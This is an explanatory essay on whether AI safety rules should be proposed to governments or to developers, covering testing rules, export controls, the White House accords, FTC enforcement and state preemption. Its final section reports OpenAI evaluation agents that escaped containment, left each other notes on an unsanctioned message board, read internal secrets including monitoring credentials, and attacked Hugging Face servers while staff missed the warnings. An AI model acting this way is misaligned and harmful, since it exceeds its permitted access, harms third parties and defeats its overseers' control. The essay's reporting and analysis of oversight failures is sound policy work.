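# AI policy for governments and AI policy for companies: whom to address, and why some researchers work on developers' own rules

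## AI developers, governments and the rules each can make

Rules for advanced artificial intelligence come mainly from governments, which can write them into law, and from the companies that build the most capable AI models, which can adopt them as their own practice. People who want this technology to develop safely make proposals to both, and many of those proposals would make sense for either.

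Suppose a researcher has designed a rule that developers must test dangerous models before anyone uses them. The tests might measure how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer networks on its own. The researcher could propose the rule to a legislature or to the developers. A legislature could require every company in its territory to run the tests and punish those that don't, but it may take years to pass a bill, or never pass one. The managers of a single developer could adopt the rule within weeks, but it would apply only to that developer, and they could later drop it.

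In older industries the government often does such testing itself. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, contrasts this with the small division of the US Commerce Department that assesses AI models. That division, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. It also depends on the developers' consent, because it tests models before release under agreements they signed with the Commerce Department, as Frazier and Rozenshtein explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

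### Frontier developers and their decisions

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that campaigns for federal rules on these models, defines them in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier this year may therefore fall well behind it next year, and so may the company that made it. The Center names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other US companies working on frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones.

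A handful of firms make decisions about AI that, for other dangerous technologies, they would share with a public authority. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, Chesterman (2026) writes that these decisions include what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He adds that the same companies increasingly control the infrastructure and expertise on which any outside control would depend.

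These decisions come in a rough order. A developer first chooses the model's size, its training data and the abilities it should have. It has to secure the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone who copies them has the model. It chooses the tests and decides which results would count as too dangerous. Its staff may then use the model inside the company before any customer sees it. Finally, the developer releases the model to a few chosen partners, to the general public, or as a free download that nobody can recall.

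The researcher's testing rule could apply at any of these points. A rule about release would not cover internal use, although a model that can attack computer networks may do harm from inside the company that built it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the US House of Representatives, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

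### What governments can do and companies cannot

Researchers on AI governance often sort policy measures by who can use them. In *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, Maas (2023) lists separate "levers" for developers, governments and international organisations, and then asks how other people might influence each of these actors. Governmental levers differ from the others because a state can compel companies to follow rules they never agreed to.

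Legislation is the most familiar way for governments to set rules for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks (documents on how they assess and limit severe risks) and to report critical incidents. Licensing is a stricter form, in which a company needs an official's approval before it can act. Under the MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, developers of advanced models would need approval before each release.

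Fines and liability apply after a company breaks a rule or causes harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company found liable pays the injured party instead. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Fines and liability don't block a release, but they give companies a reason to test their models first.

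Governments are also large customers and can set terms for what they buy. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the US Department of Defense's classified systems. A government can also use its position as a customer to threaten a developer. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, this followed Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of its own contract for classified work.

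A government can act quickly when it already has the legal power, as the US did with export controls in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer them, even to a foreign national on Anthropic's own staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer that same day.

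The department has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act allows officials to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but never one this broad about an AI model. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department lifted the directive on 30 June. A government had therefore kept two leading models off the market for eighteen days without any statute on AI safety.

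The same power covers the hardware that developers need. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Finally, states can make treaties. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

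Governments also apply a good deal of informal pressure, which falls between these formal instruments and a company's free choice. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners and said that the US government had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress sees these events as a de facto licensing system. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews. The executive order behind the policy also rules out any mandatory licence. OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that the government made a request, but whether the company could safely have refused has to be inferred from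 what had just happened to Anthropic.

### What companies can do without a law

A developer can restrain itself without a legislator's permission. It can set conditions on a model's release, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing. It can restrict what customers do with a model after release. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids customers from using its models to develop weapons. A developer can also shape the model's own behaviour. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should act and which instructions they should prioritise when instructions conflict.

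Other measures concern the company more than the model. A developer can change its board so that someone other than the product managers has a say over safety, and it can let outsiders inspect its work. In the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (October 2026), Meta points to efforts to refine its board's governance structure, OpenAI commits to embedding external assessors, and Anthropic says it is bringing in independent evaluators. The companies gave these descriptions of their own work to a reporter when critics were accusing the industry of policing itself. The descriptions don't specify what the assessors may see or whether they may publish it.

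The testing rule has a practical advantage as company policy because managers can apply it at stages that no outsider observes, such as the middle of a training run or the first week of internal use, and can rewrite the tests as soon as they stop being informative. But a developer cannot apply the rule to competitors, require them to show their results, or fine anyone.

### Intergovernmental bodies

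Bodies that cover many countries mostly bind states, if they bind anyone, so a researcher who takes a rule to one to get round the competitor problem still depends on national governments to apply it to companies. A treaty obliges the governments that ratify it, and each must pass or enforce domestic law before the treaty affects a company. Even the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions bind member states, relies on those states to apply its sanctions to firms.

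The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, applies to companies indirectly, through states. It obliges states to address the risks that private companies' AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state may either apply the convention's obligations to those companies or take other suitable measures, so two countries could both comply and still set quite different requirements for a developer.

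Inspection by an international agency would also depend on national governments. Proposals for new institutions often use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and its inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements that the host states have accepted. An equivalent for AI could send testers into developers' offices only after the United States, China and any other home state of a frontier developer had consented.

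The European Union is the main exception. Its members have given it a power that few other bodies made up of states have, which is to pass regulations that apply to companies directly, without national parliaments having to adopt them. The AI Act is one of these regulations, and it also covers foreign developers that offer their models on the European market.

So far governments have shown little wish to build something stronger at the global level. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as overwhelmingly non-binding. He cites a 2024 United Nations count that found only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. He writes that at the UN's Summit of the Future that year there was no appetite for an ambitious new institution and even less money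 for one. The researcher could still ask an international body to recommend a standard that national legislators might copy, but this is the weakest of the routes for binding developers soon.

### The position in December 2026

The law on frontier AI is incomplete and varies by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, but does not make them wait for official approval. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November, lists California's act, in effect since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI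 accord on Thursday* reports that they are to hire external auditors by 31 December under the accord. A voluntary framework for government testing has been complete since August but was still unpublished when Conner (2026) examined it in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions*. Three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but none has passed. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, but Trump keeps his veto, and the law firm Crowell & Moring judges the scope and timing of any new law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In the meantime, developers' own rules cover most of what happens before a release, including which tests a model must pass and what follows if it fails.

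## What separates government policy from corporate policy

Whether a proposed testing rule is government policy or corporate policy depends on whom the researcher asks to act. Government policy consists of rules or actions proposed for a state, or a body made up of states, to adopt. Corporate policy consists of rules or practices proposed for a company to adopt for itself.

The body a researcher addresses may differ from the one whose conduct the researcher wants to change. When legislators pass a testing rule, for example, developers do the testing. The two are easy to confuse because nearly all rules on frontier AI end up governing the same few companies, whoever adopts them.

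Knowing the addressee is not always enough to understand a rule. Suppose a state passes a law under which each developer must write its own safety framework and follow it. The law is government policy, but the developers decide which tests to run. Or suppose a president invites executives to the White House to sign a pledge. The companies adopt the pledge for themselves, so it is corporate policy, although they might never have made it without the invitation. Four questions bring out these differences:

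- Who adopts the rule?
- Who writes it?
- Whose conduct does it govern?
- Who enforces it?

### Five cases

The table lists the answers to the four questions for five arrangements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an example of a developer's own framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is an example of a law that makes developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Providers of general-purpose models can sign the EU code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded after they signed the White House commitments of 2023, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*.

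| Arrangement | Who adopts it | Who writes it | Whose conduct it governs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer's | The developer's managers and board |
| A law that makes developers follow their own frameworks | A legislature | Legislators write the duty, and each developer writes its framework | That of the developers the law covers | A public authority, such as a state attorney general |
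| The EU code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | The signers' | The Commission, through the AI Act |
| The White House agreements of 2023 and 2026 | Companies that choose to sign | The White House and the companies | The signers' | No designated body, though possibly the Federal Trade Commission |
| An industry standards body | Its member companies | The members together | The members' | The members, if anyone |

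A developer's own framework is the simplest case, because the answer to every question is the developer. The others need more explanation.

Anyone who wants a law that makes developers follow their own frameworks has to persuade legislators, but the developers decide what those frameworks contain. Someone who wants a framework to include a test for autonomous hacking can therefore go straight to the developer, which must by law run the test once it has added it. This arrangement is called enforced self-regulation, and the state's role in it varies. The consulting firm ML Strategies describes the California and New York laws as "disclosure-only", although California's also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It contrasts them with the Illinois law, which goes further by requiring audits.

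The EU code resembles corporate policy in that companies can refuse to sign it. Meta said it would refuse, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *The Week in AI Governance*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign. But a company that refuses still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. Companies are therefore choosing how to comply with a law, so the code is much closer to government policy than a pledge with no law behind it would be. For this reason, Zvi thinks the code considerably strengthens the companies' earlier commitments.

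A proposal can also be addressed to an industry body such as the Forum, whose members are competitors. Such a proposal is still corporate policy, because the members would adopt the rule for themselves, but no single developer can decide whether the body adopts it. Members may accept a costly test more readily if their rivals do too. However, they can do little about a member that breaks the rule and nothing about a company that never joined. If a legislature later writes the body's standard into law, a public authority then enforces a rule that the companies wrote.

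### The White House agreements

US presidents have twice asked AI companies to sign safety commitments. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them in September.

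According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their products internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats, label AI-generated content by watermarking or other means, and share information about risks and vulnerabilities. Lawyers at another firm, Slaughter and May, doubted that the promises would change much. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, they pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitments didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

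On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

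Most of the wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the accord, each company should:

- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
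- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working as intended;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive the internal and external reports, and make sure that staff fix what the reports identify.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Such meetings between competitors can raise antitrust problems, and Amodei had asked the government earlier that month to waive antitrust restrictions for safety work. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that it is unclear whether Trump's signature endorses this request, but that companies could plausibly read the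 signature as a signal that antitrust officials would leave them alone.

### How the 2026 accord differs from the 2023 commitments

Only five of the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 signed again: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. xAI signed for the first time. The 2026 accord is also less detailed, as Martin notes, and its four commitments don't include labelling AI-generated content or sharing information about risks.

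Most of the 2023 promises concerned what companies would do to their products, whereas the 2026 accord is largely about who checks the companies. In 2023 the companies promised external testing of products before release, and in 2026 they agreed to have outsiders assess their controls, which also operate during training. An auditor could properly report that a developer's monitoring works as designed without judging whether a particular model is safe to release. The accord also does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

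Sanger (2026), a journalist who compared the two agreements, writes that the 2026 signers also agreed to let independent specialists work alongside their developers and raise the alarm if something went wrong. The four commitments contain no such promise and mention only an external auditor or evaluator. Amodei called for permanent embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to them, but both did so before the accord and separately from it. Several of the signers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to have independent evaluators, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026), so for them the third commitment repeated an existing promise.

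The accord is also separate from the unpublished framework for government testing of models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a meeting in August where the White House discussed that framework with developers.

### Why neither agreement is legally binding

In both years the government relied on the companies' consent instead of compelling them. The 2026 accord creates no federal requirement, sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and establishes no certification process, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day he used a formal legal instrument for a different purpose, signing an executive order that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility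 Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

A government can make binding agreements with companies when a statute gives it the power. Martin was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates such agreements when a foreign investment may threaten national security. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Martin finds the accord's language far too weak by that standard. Its signers "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place, and he says any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He finds "will" only in the sentence about regular meetings.

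His reading leaves out one sentence that The Western Journal quotes. After calling the controls and audits critical, the signers add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord is still not a law or an enforceable contract, but the companies are publicly stating what they intend to do, which is stronger than saying what they "should" do.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration recognised at the time that they would not be sufficient and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. The 2026 signers leave a similar next step open, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

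### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could punish a broken promise

A nonbinding agreement may still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces a statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. In its commentary on the accord, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses the argument that public commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them.

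On this argument, the FTC can bring a deception case against a developer that announces that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but has hired no auditor. Business customers consider such announcements when they choose whose model to use, so a false one misleads them about something that matters to them. The agency would need to show only that the company's conduct did not match its words, not that the accord was binding or that any model was dangerous.

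The FTC's recent conduct gives the argument some support. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes an FTC approach that limits legal theories likely to hold back AI innovation but preserves the agency's authority over deceptive commercial practices. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their models' outputs away from accuracy. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls the agency's view of its deception power "fairly aggressive". After a wave of security breaches by AI agents, the FTC also opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026). Baker Botts does not link the investigation to the accord.

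How widely the argument applies depends on the wording of each promise. An investigator could establish fairly easily whether a company works with an external auditor or whether its board has an independent committee, but it would be much harder to prove that internal controls were not "robust". Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord neither defines this term nor offers a way to measure it. The Cato Institute asks who would decide the matter, whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, and what sanctions the government could use.

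The FTC would also have to be willing to act. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, has said that its current chair leaves all such decisions to Trump, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*. Khan is a critic of the administration, but if she is right, a case against a company that signed the accord would need approval from Trump, who also signed it.

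Even a willing agency could hold companies only to what they had said. A developer that never signed has made no such promise, and one that signed could publicly withdraw before changing its practice. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as an industry custom that applies to everyone, though it expects this to take time. For now, the threat of an FTC case gives signers a reason to follow the parts of the accord that outsiders can check, but it doesn't oblige other developers to do the same.

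### Corporate governance, lobbying and entity-based regulation

Corporate governance in the narrow sense is how a company's board, owners and internal checks direct and control it. It overlaps with corporate policy. The board committee in the 2026 accord is part of both, while a rule about which test results should delay a release is corporate policy but not in itself corporate governance. Governments also regulate corporate governance. Company law sets directors' duties, and Anthropic can be a public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit, only because state law provides for that form. A proposal to change developers' boards could therefore go to the companies or to a legislature.

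A company that lobbies a government to act is proposing government policy. In September 2026, for example, Amodei argued that regulating all frontier developers in the United States would be the most effective way to slow the development of new models. Companies may have commercial reasons for such proposals. According to Baker Botts, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. Lobbying can still be the subject of corporate policy. A researcher who asks a developer to stop opposing a testing bill is addressing the company, even though the aim is a law.

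Laws can also target companies directly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a law on frontier AI should apply to developers based on their own characteristics, such as spending more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. They call this entity-based regulation and contrast it with laws that apply to particular models or uses of AI.

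Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that never became law. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Critics objected that computing would get cheaper and bring many models besides frontier ones over this threshold, so legislators added a second condition based on a training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a deeper problem in that the risks of an AI system increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, which a training threshold does not measure. Some risks involve no particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a developer's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that use-based laws impose compliance costs on the people who use AI, which may deter them from adopting it and so burden developers indirectly.

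Entity-based rules would often cover a developer's procedures, so they could look much like the company's own safety framework. They are still government policy, because a legislature has to adopt them and a developer could not drop them when they became inconvenient. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out laws on models and uses, and they leave open how strict the requirements on companies should be.

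### Wider uses of "corporate governance"

Some researchers use "corporate governance of AI" in a much wider sense that covers how people manage, operate, regulate and finance the companies that develop and deploy AI, and so includes government regulation. It also involves many people beyond the board. Managers, workers and investors can change a company from the inside, while business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments can do so from the outside.

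The wide sense helps explain why a company changed its behaviour. In 2018 Google's managers withdrew the company from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used AI to classify drone video. They did so after workers protested and journalists covered the dispute, so an account limited to Google's management would leave out most of the explanation.

However, the wide sense removes a distinction that people need when deciding what to work on. If "corporate" means everything that affects a company, a bill in Congress and a developer's testing policy both count as corporate governance, and it makes no sense to ask whether government or corporate work deserves more effort. The wide sense also makes it hard to tell whether either kind of work is neglected. A funder counting the people who work on corporate governance would include everyone drafting laws for AI companies, and might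 conclude that developers' own rules were getting plenty of attention when hardly anyone was working on them.

The nine kinds of actor still matter under the narrower definition, since any of them can make a proposal. Google's workers proposed corporate policy when they asked their managers to leave Project Maven. If they had asked Congress to stop the Department of Defense from running the project, they would have been proposing government policy.

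## The argument that companies should act first

Jade Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, argued that companies should act before governments. The text is a transcript of a 2018 talk, given years before any law on frontier models. A researcher with a testing rule might expect to start with governments, since only a government can bind every developer.

By governance, Leung means the norms, processes and institutions that steer a group of actors towards solving a collective action problem, which is one that all of them would like solved but none can solve alone. Legislation is only part of this. A company that publishes a good safety test for others to use is also governing in her sense. Her argument has three premises:

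1. States are ill-equipped to lead in the formative stage of AI governance, when the first rules and institutions take shape.
2. Developers are better placed to lead at that stage, and perhaps best placed of all.
3. Developers have reasons of their own to lead in the public interest.

She concludes that developers should lead, but says they are not enough on their own. They cannot pass laws, their interests sometimes diverge from the public's, and it often takes an independent organisation to check whether companies comply.

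### Leung's reasons

Leung accepts three arguments for letting states lead. States are the only legitimate political authorities, they alone can legislate, and they have an explicit mandate to provide public goods that nobody else has enough reason to pay for. But she argues that a state can have all of these and still govern a new technology badly.

Governments struggle to regulate AI partly because it spreads beyond any one state's jurisdiction. Legislators also write rules for the current technology, which soon changes. Officials lack the expertise to judge where AI is heading, so they tend either to restrict it early out of fear or to do too little too late.

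She says developers have fewer of these problems. Their staff build the technology and see new results immediately, so they can design rules that fit it and adapt them as it changes. Developers also have customers, suppliers and employees in many countries and are used to working across borders.

Leung asks her audience to believe only that companies pursue profit, not that they are kind, and argues that profit can push them towards the public interest. Regulation that a company had no part in shaping can be very costly, as biotechnology firms found with product bans and export controls, so a company has reason to behave well before regulators step in. Customers and employees may also leave a company whose conduct they dislike, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced such a backlash over AI. Companies also need working markets and stable societies, which badly governed AI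 could destroy.

She adds that companies already do this kind of work without calling it governance. IBM, for example, helped develop early encryption products that largely became American standards, and firms in many industries disclose their climate risks.

The conclusion also depends on others following the leaders, which Leung mentions only briefly. If neither rivals nor states follow, a developer that adopts the testing rule restrains only itself.

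### Governments' speed and expertise

Leung's first premise fits the US Congress well. Eight years after her talk, the US still had no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December). The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 but has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, more than two years before California's act took effect.

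Slowness only partly explains the American record, because the White House was also trying to stop the states from acting. A higher level of government can sometimes block the laws of a lower one, which lawyers call preemption. Congress declined to preempt state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

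Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Neither step is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president and the FTC have no power to override state law.

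State lawmakers may have felt the pressure anyway. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

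Legislators did write rules in these cases, a bill in Utah and a law in Colorado, so the cases don't show that they were too slow or too ignorant to do it. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Chesterman finds a similar reluctance in most countries, whose governments fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. A researcher might change an unwilling government's mind or wait for an election, but neither would help if the government were incapable of writing rules.

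California, New York and Illinois did pass laws on frontier developers, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills, but its count includes AI laws of every kind.

Congress could still override some of these laws. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Fiefia has objected to another version of preemption, a three-year ban on state rules. "Three years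 is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel that Keith covered. He argues from the speed of the technology that more legislatures should stay free to act, whereas Leung cited it as a reason not to rely on them.

Governments differ greatly in expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests frontier models, some before release. Its smaller US counterpart has been much less stable. The Associated Press reports that in April 2026 officials hired a director for the US centre and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The British example suggests that a state can acquire expertise if it pays for it. However, the institute relies on developers for access to their models, so its expertise is of little use when a company refuses to provide it.

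One reader of Leung's transcript objected that she had attacked a caricature of regulation. Legislators can set general principles and leave the details to specialists, or require a company to show that it has taken suitable precautions without telling it which ones. The reader cited the UK's nuclear regulator, among other examples. This is a good answer to the claim that laws go out of date, because a duty to test for dangerous abilities can outlast any particular test. But somebody in government still needs the expertise to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

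Leung's premise also applies only to the formative stage. That stage is ending for published safety frameworks, which some states now require by law. It has hardly begun for tests during training or internal use, where developers still mostly set their own rules.

### What developers know and what they notice

A developer's staff know more about its models than any regulator does, so they are well suited to designing tests. But a company that leads on governance must also notice when its own precautions fail, and OpenAI was slow to do so in the summer of 2026.

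OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models, which were acting as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, running their own code on 41 of its servers. The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details of its technical report from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The "message board" is a software store inside OpenAI where the agents left each other notes.

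| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to agents using the message board, and decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | Opened an incident after the agents had caused an outage, then rebuilt the system and let evaluations resume |
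| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack, which had begun around 11 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | Connected that activity with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public that its models were involved |

Hugging Face thus disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

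OpenAI had early signs of the problem. One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June, yet the leaders of the July response did not know the board existed. The company also had records of a training run in which agents communicated without permission increasingly often, but its staff found that trend only after the attack, when they searched the records with better monitoring software. Meanwhile, the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

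Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June, so outsiders have mainly OpenAI's explanation of why staff did not act on them.

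A court may obtain a fuller account. On 16 November California sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are not specific to AI. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that it ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape while assuring the public that it had strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Bonta also speaks of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases of lost control that OpenAI reported to his office,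 not confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled.

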